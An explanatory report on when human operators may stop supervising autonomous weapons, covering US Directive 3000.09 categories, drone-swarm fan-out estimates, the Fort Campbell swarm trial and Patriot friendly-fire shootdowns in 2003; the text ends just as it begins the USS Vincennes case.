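# When human operators may be relieved of supervising autonomous military systems

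## What does it mean for a person to supervise an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by the person who runs it, the operator. The commander is the officer who authorises the weapon's use and answers for it. Dozens of militaries use missile defences of this kind, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. With many of these weapons, an operator watches and can stop an attack. The question is when a commander may do without this supervision, because an attack comes too fast for a person to judge or because the operator has lost contact with the weapon.

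Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the department first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year.

### One engagement, from detection to strike

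In a hypothetical example, a battery of interceptor missiles guards an air base. The stages of the example follow the engagement functions that the Department of Defense lists in the 2023 Directive. Before anything is in the air, the commander authorises the battery for a certain period, area and kind of target, and the operator activates it. An hour later, the radar detects a low, fast object. Software tracks it, compares its speed, height and course with those of known threats, and labels it a cruise missile. The operator sees the label and can overrule it, for example if a friendly aircraft is due back on that bearing.

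The system then moves the track to the top of the operator's list and calculates when to fire. If the operator has to approve, the launcher waits for a button press. If the operator only holds a veto, the launcher fires at the calculated time unless someone stops it. On a quiet day the two arrangements look alike, because the same person sits at the same console with the same few seconds to act. But if the operator hesitates or looks away, a battery that needs approval may let a real missile hit the base, while one that fires unless vetoed may shoot down the friendly aircraft.

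After launch, the operator can at most abort, which works only if the interceptor still receives commands and has time to turn away or destroy itself. The operator can switch the battery off at any time, but this only prevents further launches and doesn't stop a missile already in flight.

An operator who cannot tell what the machine is doing can make little use of these powers. The 2023 Directive therefore requires an interface that makes clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, gives feedback on the system's status, and provides clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The White House memorandum calls much the same thing "controllability", meaning that someone can monitor what a system does and correct it.

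### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the operator as in the loop (a person approves each engagement), on the loop (a person watches and can veto) or out of the loop (nobody is involved after activation). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a short primer for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the American categories of semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons, respectively.

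Under the 2023 definitions, an autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 text used "human operator" throughout. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the Pentagon dropped "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023 but defined an operator as a person, so the change did not let software fill the role.

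The match with the loop phrases is useful but inexact in two places. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so in American terms a weapon is still autonomous when someone is watching it. And the semi-autonomous category depends on who chooses the target, not who fires. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find and track potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end. A "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to its target after launch, counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back. A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore fly its last minutes with no supervision, which is less than an autonomous weapon gets if its operator is ready to stop it throughout.

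### Which tanks did the operator select?

An operator may select a group of targets and leave the rest to the weapon, so the definition of a group matters. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary by the man who led the drafting of the 2012 Directive, says the term "specific target group" had caused considerable confusion. The 2023 version of the Directive was the first to define the term, which means a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, or a type such as a particular model of tank, does not qualify.

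Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds a column of twelve tanks on a road. An operator marks the column and sends a dozen munitions, whose software divides the tanks among them. The weapon is acting semi-autonomously because the operator has selected a specific target group. If the operator instead sends the same munitions, with the same software, to search a valley for any tank of that model, the weapon is acting autonomously, solely because nobody knew of and selected those particular tanks beforehand.

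*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the swarm arrives. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. It is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

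For homing munitions, the Directive relies on tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker activates. That is much less likely after twenty minutes, once the column has scattered. A drone that recognises tanks by shape probably cannot tell a tank in the original column from another of the same model, so in practice it would be attacking a type of tank rather than the ones the operator selected. If a weapon cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended, the Pentagon also requires it to break off or request further input from the operator. On that reading, the swarm should request input if it can still reach an operator. But the definition itself does not limit how much time may pass between selecting a target and attacking it.

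### Weapons that an order holds back

An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The same weapon can fit both of these main definitions, in which case its category depends on how its owners have decided to use it.

Just Security gives the Altius drones of the American company Anduril as an example. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out a whole mission. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a sales description and one interview, and part of the restraint may lie in the drones' design. Whatever is true of Altius, if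 only an operating procedure makes a weapon wait for approval, a new order can remove that step without any re-engineering.

Scharre notes that older systems such as the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system offer a choice of modes with different levels of autonomy.

An American commander's freedom to give such an order depends on how the weapon will be used. The 2023 text of the Directive requires top defence officials to approve autonomous weapons, a step called senior review. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and that engage only equipment. A commander can move an air-defence battery from operator approval to operator veto and stay within that exemption. Sending attack drones out to pick their own targets falls outside it, even though the change at the console might be equally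 small. The Directive makes the heads of the combatant commands, who direct US forces in the field, responsible for preventing such use unless it has been specifically approved.

### The human-in-the-loop rule that does not exist

According to a 2022 CSIS commentary, neither the 2012 Directive nor any other Pentagon policy required a human in the loop. People often assume that US policy sets this stricter rule, and some senior officers have too. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal force against people. CSIS replied that the Directive allowed what Pelini believed was forbidden, and exempted it from senior review.

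The 2023 revision did not add the requirement. Breaking Defense reported at the time that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. The Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports about this in March 2026.

The Directive requires a weapon's design to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about the use of force. Judgment is broader here than control of the weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can exercise all of that judgment before launch. The US government said in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that no single level suits every weapon or situation.

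In June 2026, a Pentagon official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong about the Directive, whose 2023 text does not contain the phrase and expressly provides for weapons that fire without an operator's approval. It might be true of practice if "in the loop" means only that a person decided to use the weapon and answers for the result. In the strict sense of the phrase, a supervised air-defence battery in automatic mode would already contradict it.

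Congress may set a firmer rule. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. It would require that autonomous weapons allow supervision by human operators and include a way to intervene or terminate. This is closer to human-on-the-loop than human-in-the-loop control. The draft's path through the full Congress was uncertain.

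### Four ways to remove the operator

"Removing the operator" can describe four quite different events.

The mildest change is from approving each strike to being able to veto it. The operator sits at the same station and sees the same information, but a strike now goes ahead unless the operator stops it. A crew would make this change if it stopped confirming each Altius strike and kept only an abort button.

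A commander may also plan for operators to stop watching for a limited time. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles and then dives onto its target, operators flew most of the mission themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. That gap is short and begins after a person has chosen the target. An hour-long gap over a search area would carry far more risk, since the scene can change completely in that time.

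Supervision can also end because contact is lost unexpectedly. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the targets on their screens, but each drone carried enough software to adjust its course even after the radio signal failed, and to identify targets and detonate on its own. When contact is lost this way, supervision ends without anyone deciding at that moment that it should, and whoever set up the drone has already decided what it will do alone. The American categories are awkward to apply here because a weapon counts as operator-supervised by design, and still does when the link fails, although nobody is supervising it for the time being.

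Finally, some weapons never had a supervisor. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for signals that match its library of enemy radars, and then attack the source. People decide only the area, the timing and the contents of the library. CSIS notes that the drone's maker calls it an autonomous weapon. Russia's V2U attack drone, in use since February 2025, may be a newer example, but the evidence is unsettled. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence and other reports that it can select and strike targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, is inconsistent, saying in one place that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

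An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a weapon lost contact with its operator by accident or was meant to run unsupervised. A 2021 UN report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer disputes this and maintains that an operator is supposed to carry out its strikes, and a missing data link is consistent with either account.

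### The 2026 dispute over definitions

President Trump's order to update the Directive set off an argument about whether its terms still work. Those terms affect money and contracts as well as doctrine. For example, earlier in the year the AI company Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

A Just Security article recommends keeping the existing categories and defining them more precisely. It calls on the Pentagon to state how narrowly a specific target group must be defined, show how the definitions apply to weapons now in service, and explain where AI systems that plan operations and propose courses of action fit within the categories.

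CSIS would go further and count some software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The American test is based on function, so anything that can select and engage targets without an operator is an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues in its paper that software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike will soon pass that test, whether or not it sits inside a munition. In the same paper, CSIS urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, so its aim is not to hold such software back.

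The argument exposes a real gap in the 2023 Directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems and so may not cover a program that only picks targets for others to hit. The gap already matters in practice. NOTUS relays reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Even if a person approved every attack, the quality of that approval would depend on what the software had put forward.

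The remedy CSIS proposes is less clear than the diagnosis, because its scope is inconsistent. One sentence would cover the narrow class of software that can select and engage targets without a person, while another would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a logistics planner or a map.

The practical issue for supervision is who counts as the operator. By the paper's count, a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine now takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to strike. If software assigned targets to hundreds of drones, most of that work would move to whoever was watching the software. It is not clear that this person would be an operator under the 2023 Directive, which defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

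## How many drones can one person supervise?

A person can fly only one drone at a time by hand, but in tests one person has supervised about a hundred by marking a search area on a map and leaving the flying to software. The number depends on how much attention each drone needs, and an operator supervising many drones can usually give each one very little.

Armed forces want each operator to supervise more drones because operators are scarce. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that training one operator for a remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. Older, larger drones can need 150 to 200 people each, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews.

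The word "swarm" can mislead here. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reserves it for drones that communicate and change their behaviour in response to one another. He uses "drones en masse" for drones whose actions are all coordinated by people, either live or through a program written beforehand. The limits of human attention constrain these much more. The RUSI commentary *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) describes most of today's technology more modestly, as one operator running several platforms.

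### Ways of directing a group

The most direct way to supervise several drones is to control them one at a time. The operator watches a drone's video, steers it, and can break off the attack as long as the video and controls work. The operator gets a good view of one target but sees almost nothing of what the other drones are doing.

Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, describe a way to extend this method. The operator pilots a leader, and the other drones keep formation around it. Turning the leader turns the whole group, but the operator has only loose control over any other drone. In one worked example, two drones hovering 100 metres apart receive an order to reduce the gap to 50 metres. Neither can stop instantly, so they overshoot, and the gap then swings between 40 and 60 metres.

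An operator can also assign a goal or an area. Saffre and colleagues suggest letting the operator paint a region on a digital map. The drones then divide the patrol among themselves and decide when each should recharge. This suits tasks that last hours or days. The operator can redraw the region or call off the patrol, but doesn't choose which drone flies where. If the drones are armed and may attack what they find, the operator doesn't choose the targets either.

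A third method uses "plays", manoeuvres that planners prepare in advance, such as surrounding a building or searching its outside walls. The roboticist Julie Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compares the operator to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. In the system her team tested, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the town with icons for the vehicles. Vehicles on the same task shared a colour. A side panel listed the plays in progress. The operator could end any of them, or order a single vehicle to stop or return.

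In management by exception, the software notifies the operator of each action it is about to take and proceeds unless the operator objects. This is the veto arrangement used in an air-defence battery, applied to many vehicles. For *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell built a simulator that displayed a yellow box 30 seconds before a drone armed and a red box 30 seconds before it fired. The operator could veto each action separately within that time.

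Saffre and colleagues cite evidence that operators perform better under management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator objects, than when it waits for their consent. That is plausible if performance means completing the mission, since the mission doesn't stall while the operator is busy, but it doesn't follow that operators stop more bad shots.

### The fan-out estimate

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.)

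Each robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

If that share is a tenth, ten robots use up all of the operator's time. Fan-out is one divided by the share, which simplifies to:

vehicles per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The formula gives 300 ÷ 30 + 1, or 11 drones. While the first drone works alone, the operator has just enough time to deal with ten others.

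That assumes the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that drones often wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 30 seconds of waiting cuts the number of these drones that one operator can supervise by almost half, to 300 ÷ 60 + 1, or 6.

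Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays by having 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person used one of four interfaces, with three people per interface: a table of times, a graphic timeline, a timeline with advice from the computer, and a timeline on which the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events that called for a new plan and one with 13.

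Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busier session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the interface. The 36% drop was for the veto interface, so automating the shots reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The advice led people to lose track of the drones because they became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods that the computer had predicted.

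The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only three people per interface. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the delay times don't carry over to real operations. But the main cause of delay, an operator not knowing that anything is wrong, isn't unique to the simulator.

### When eleven drones need attention at once

The formula uses averages, as if the drones needed help one at a time and at convenient intervals. If all 11 drones in the example need help at once, perhaps because they have run into the same unexpected threat, the operator turns to the first immediately, but the last waits 300 seconds.

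Five minutes matters a great deal when an operator has 30 seconds to veto a shot, though it may not when a drone is circling over an empty field. If all 11 drones announce a shot at once and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each one, ten shots go ahead unexamined. If each judgement takes 10 seconds, eight still do.

Attackers have good reason to cause this bunching. In *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, a July 2026 report for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan quotes Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces. Pavlenko said that Russia launches hundreds of drones at once but that they arrive at different times, which gives Ukraine time to react. If an attacker made its drones arrive together, their requests for approval would also come together.

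Even without bunching, eleven drones that each take an eleventh of the operator's time would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of 11 is 7.7, so seven drones would be a more sensible limit, before allowing for any waiting.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the usual estimates are too high. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. Checking too early wastes the operator's attention, and checking too late leaves the robot stuck.

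Fan-out has a more basic limitation when applied to weapons. It counts the vehicles an operator can keep working, but does not account for whether the operator makes good decisions about what the vehicles attack.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

RUSI cites a 2007 study that predicted a limit of five vehicles per person, even with perfect autonomy, and says that one person can control 100 drones today. The most detailed evidence for the higher figure is in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), which emphatically concludes that one person can.

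The test was part of OFFSET, a programme on swarm tactics run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, small flying and driving robots searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, for information leading to a high-value target. The operator, called the swarm commander, worked in a building with no view of the swarm. The two people who took turns in the role had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system, so few people could have been better prepared.

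Adams and colleagues collected data in 12 shifts, eight in the mock town and four in a hotel conference room, where the team used simulated vehicles because of rain. Sensors recorded the operator's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score out of 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the operators also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

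The researchers could not measure the visual part of the score because the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. This is a large gap, since watching the display was probably among the heaviest demands on the operator. The noise meter also kept failing, and stress seems to have inflated the score for physical effort.

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3.1%) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, usually in short bursts.

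The number of vehicles doesn't explain those bursts well. The shift with the largest share of overload scores (72 of 761) involved 26 simulated vehicles. Another shift that day had up to 93 vehicles and no overload, though the tasks were different and the operator may have been too. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while an operator was trying to send orders to 30 simulated vehicles and the communications network kept failing.

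The operator also struggled when the team demonstrated the swarm to visitors on 16 November and tried to get all 91 real vehicles moving at once and keep them busy. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores showed overload, while the operator hurried to free vehicles that had blocked one another. After the visitors left, the operator was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to work out which vehicles were still active.

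Both operators said that selecting individual vehicles made the work harder. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to do it, for instance when it mixed real and simulated drones and a wrong choice might have endangered the safety crew. The same operator said "We were flying blind" when recalling position reports that ran half a minute or more behind.

The figure of one person to a hundred robots needs some qualification. On 16 November, one operator sent out 103 different vehicles, but only 91 real ones were available, so at least 12 must have been simulated. In the largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area and 50 simulated ones, two operators divided the town between them. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the operator what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system in the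 same exercise, whose developers tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

None of the robots in Adams and colleagues' study carried live weapons. To "neutralise" a target, a robot moved close and exchanged a Bluetooth signal with it. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for fighters, civilians and explosives. A camera read each tag and software looked up what it represented, so the operator never had to decide from a blurred image whether a person was a fighter.

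Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could add to the operator's workload. Live video might help an operator check a target, but in earlier exercises the team found that the pictures were poor and bandwidth was limited. The study is good evidence that a trained person can keep a large swarm on its mission, but it did not test whether that person would catch a mistaken attack.

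### What armies have in the field

The ratios reported from combat are much smaller. According to The Decoder, Ukrainian sources say that software from the company Swarmer has been used in more than 100 missions, typically with three to eight drones, and that tests have involved up to 25. The operator chooses the target area and authorises the attack once the drones have found a target. The drones then decide among themselves which one strikes and when.

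The software reportedly cuts the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. With three to eight drones, that is between one and about 2.7 drones per person. If the test with 25 drones used a crew of the same size, it had only about eight per person. A mission with eight drones can still be accurately described as one operator controlling eight drones, because only one of the three crew members is called a drone operator.

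Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, gave Defense One (2025) a far larger total, saying that front-line troops had used the company's software in more than 70,000 operations. The two totals may be compatible, since a drone can use the software without being part of a swarm, but the larger one is a company's claim about its own product.

Other accounts from 2026 are more cautious. Pavlenko told Janes that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". He counts only software that lets drones coordinate a strike without an operator's involvement, which would exclude Swarmer's system if a person authorises each attack. RUSI defines swarms more loosely but still finds that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Most of the cheap drones there have one operator each, and many uncrewed systems elsewhere need several.

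Higher ratios of drones to operators on the front line are still only a forecast. The dev.ua article *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator* reports Ukrainian politician Roman Kostenko's prediction that such swarms could patrol the ground between the two armies as early as 2026. They would record movement and detect targets while one operator oversaw the whole system.

In the United States, the evidence consists mainly of development programmes and demonstrations. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a programme that began in January 2026 with a challenge to industry. It aims to let one operator direct different makes of drone, on land, at sea and in the air, as a team. The Pentagon says the software reduces workload. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed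 ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration in November that included coordinated drone strikes alongside armed ground vehicles and existing missiles. The army held the demonstration to help it choose equipment for future units.

China has shown its Atlas system on state television, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CETC, a state-owned electronics company, has warned against reading too much into such displays, because hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, in the state-run Global Times). The company lists survivability, situational awareness and decision-making among the things to test instead.

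There seems to be no public equivalent of the Fort Campbell workload data for armed drones in combat. The best-supported position is that one trained person can direct about a hundred unarmed robots through plays, while crews in Ukraine typically direct a handful of armed drones and still authorise the attack.

### From judging strikes to judging the plan

An operator can give each drone six minutes of attention an hour when supervising ten, but only 36 seconds when supervising a hundred. If it takes 30 seconds to judge a strike properly, one person can approve at most 120 strikes an hour, however many drones are in the air. Better software can reduce the time the operator spends on flying and avoiding collisions, but to authorise more than 120 strikes an hour, the operator must spend less time on each or approve them in groups.

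RUSI's guest commentary describes the operator of the future as a supervisor who sets objectives and limits, authorises engagements and gives the drones new tasks as the situation changes. This works while engagements are few or spread out. When many happen close together, the operator can think carefully only before the drones set off.

In the Fort Campbell system, for example, mission plans had phases, and vehicles waited for the operator's signal before starting the next one. On 17 November, before starting a plan with simulated vehicles, an operator checked that it wouldn't also launch real ones. The operator then sent three signals within about a minute, dispatching vehicles to the west, east and centre of the town. The operator had made one careful judgement about the plan but had not assessed what each vehicle would do when it arrived.

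A mistake at that stage affects many vehicles. One operator said that running a plan took little effort but caused a lot of anxiety, because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". The same operator saw no real way to revise the plan's structure once new threats appeared. The team generally ran the plan as written and dealt with surprises by issuing extra plays, which drove up the workload.

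How much an operator can do after launch also depends on where the swarm makes its decisions. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, distinguish between setting limits beforehand, supervising in real time and reviewing actions afterwards. If a central computer assigns the tasks, an operator can watch and correct it. If the drones coordinate with each other directly, the group's behaviour emerges from many small interactions, and approving each decision becomes virtually impossible. The operator can still set limits beforehand and review the results. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour central control for high-stakes missions on these grounds, though they base their ratings on other people's studies and ran no trial. A force that expects jamming has a reason to choose a decentralised swarm despite the difficulty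 of supervising it, because it copes better with poor communications.

Having the operator judge the plan can also change how the 2023 Directive classifies the weapon. If the plan names only a search area and a type of target, the drones count as autonomous weapons, even if the operator watches every one.

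## How well do human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes?

An operator who is watching a weapon and has the power to stop it may still let it hit the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft with trained crews at the controls. Later investigations describe in unusual detail how supervision fails. They can't show how often it succeeds, because cases in which an operator stops a mistaken shot don't lead to an inquiry.

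To stop a wrong strike, an operator has to notice a problem, understand it, have time to act, and be willing to overrule the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for human oversight, similarly requires that people be able to detect errors and that the interventions open to them work. If each of the four conditions for stopping a strike were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, the operator would stop only about 41% of wrong strikes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

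### The Tornado

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator's approval to fire, while its automatic mode fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for decades and helped lead the Army's study of why its crews had failed. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely.

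In Iraq, Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded signal to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire. Their interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

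The crew had very little to check the symbol against. As MIT Technology Review explains, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The software had classified the Tornado by its flight profile, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that the weapon chose its targets.)

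The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry puts the time available to the crew at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably the better one, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both countries' personnel. The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The longer figure therefore matters more for supervision, because a crew with a minute could have waited and watched instead of having to accept or reject the label at once, as they would with ten seconds.

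It isn't clear whether someone pressed a button to fire. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode. Either way, the crew could have prevented the shot but saw no reason to.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

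This safeguard failed within the same campaign. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile where one was supposed to be and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

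An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, saying there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight. To use that evidence, the director would have had to realise first that an order to get ready had launched a missile, and then that the target didn't exist.

The standby arrangement had added a human decision without making clear what the person was deciding. The director had the authority to withhold fire and apparently wanted to, but misunderstood the order's effect.

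### Why the crews believed the screen

US batteries fired on 11 supposed threats during the campaign. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft, so a crew that believed every label would have been right nine times out of 11. That record is good enough to lead crews to trust the labels, even though two errors in 11 is far too many to justify that trust.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, compares the nine missiles with about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, a ratio of roughly 4,000 to one. With some 60 Patriot batteries in the field, their radars could potentially have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate would make some of those aircraft appear on screen as threats. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews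 saw nonexistent incoming missiles and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles.

The panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but identified three shortfalls. The electronic identification system worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot's operating procedures, displays and software were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

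Hawley agrees about the third shortfall and explains how it arose. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training didn't include this warning. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Those crews practised fixed drills, and the Army's board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for people "trained to such a limited standard".

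*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) also considers causes other than the operators. It uses the Patriot shootdowns and the 1988 loss of an Iranian airliner to support a theory that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

### What the Army changed

The fastest change was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Patriot didn't fire again in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so the rule more or less put Patriot out of action. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction prevented further mistakes without letting a missile through.

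The Army also revised the software and moved towards putting firing decisions in a larger battalion command post, where more people could see more of the air picture. It taught operators to question the system's labels and trained them on situations like those of 2003.

In a 2006 operational test, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent," Hawley reported the following year. But the crews' training still had many of its old faults, so the test showed only what new software and a new command post could do with poorly prepared people.

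A decade later, Hawley found that the problems were still only partly fixed. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### The USS Vincennes

Operators can also make mistakes when the machine's data are largely right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately.

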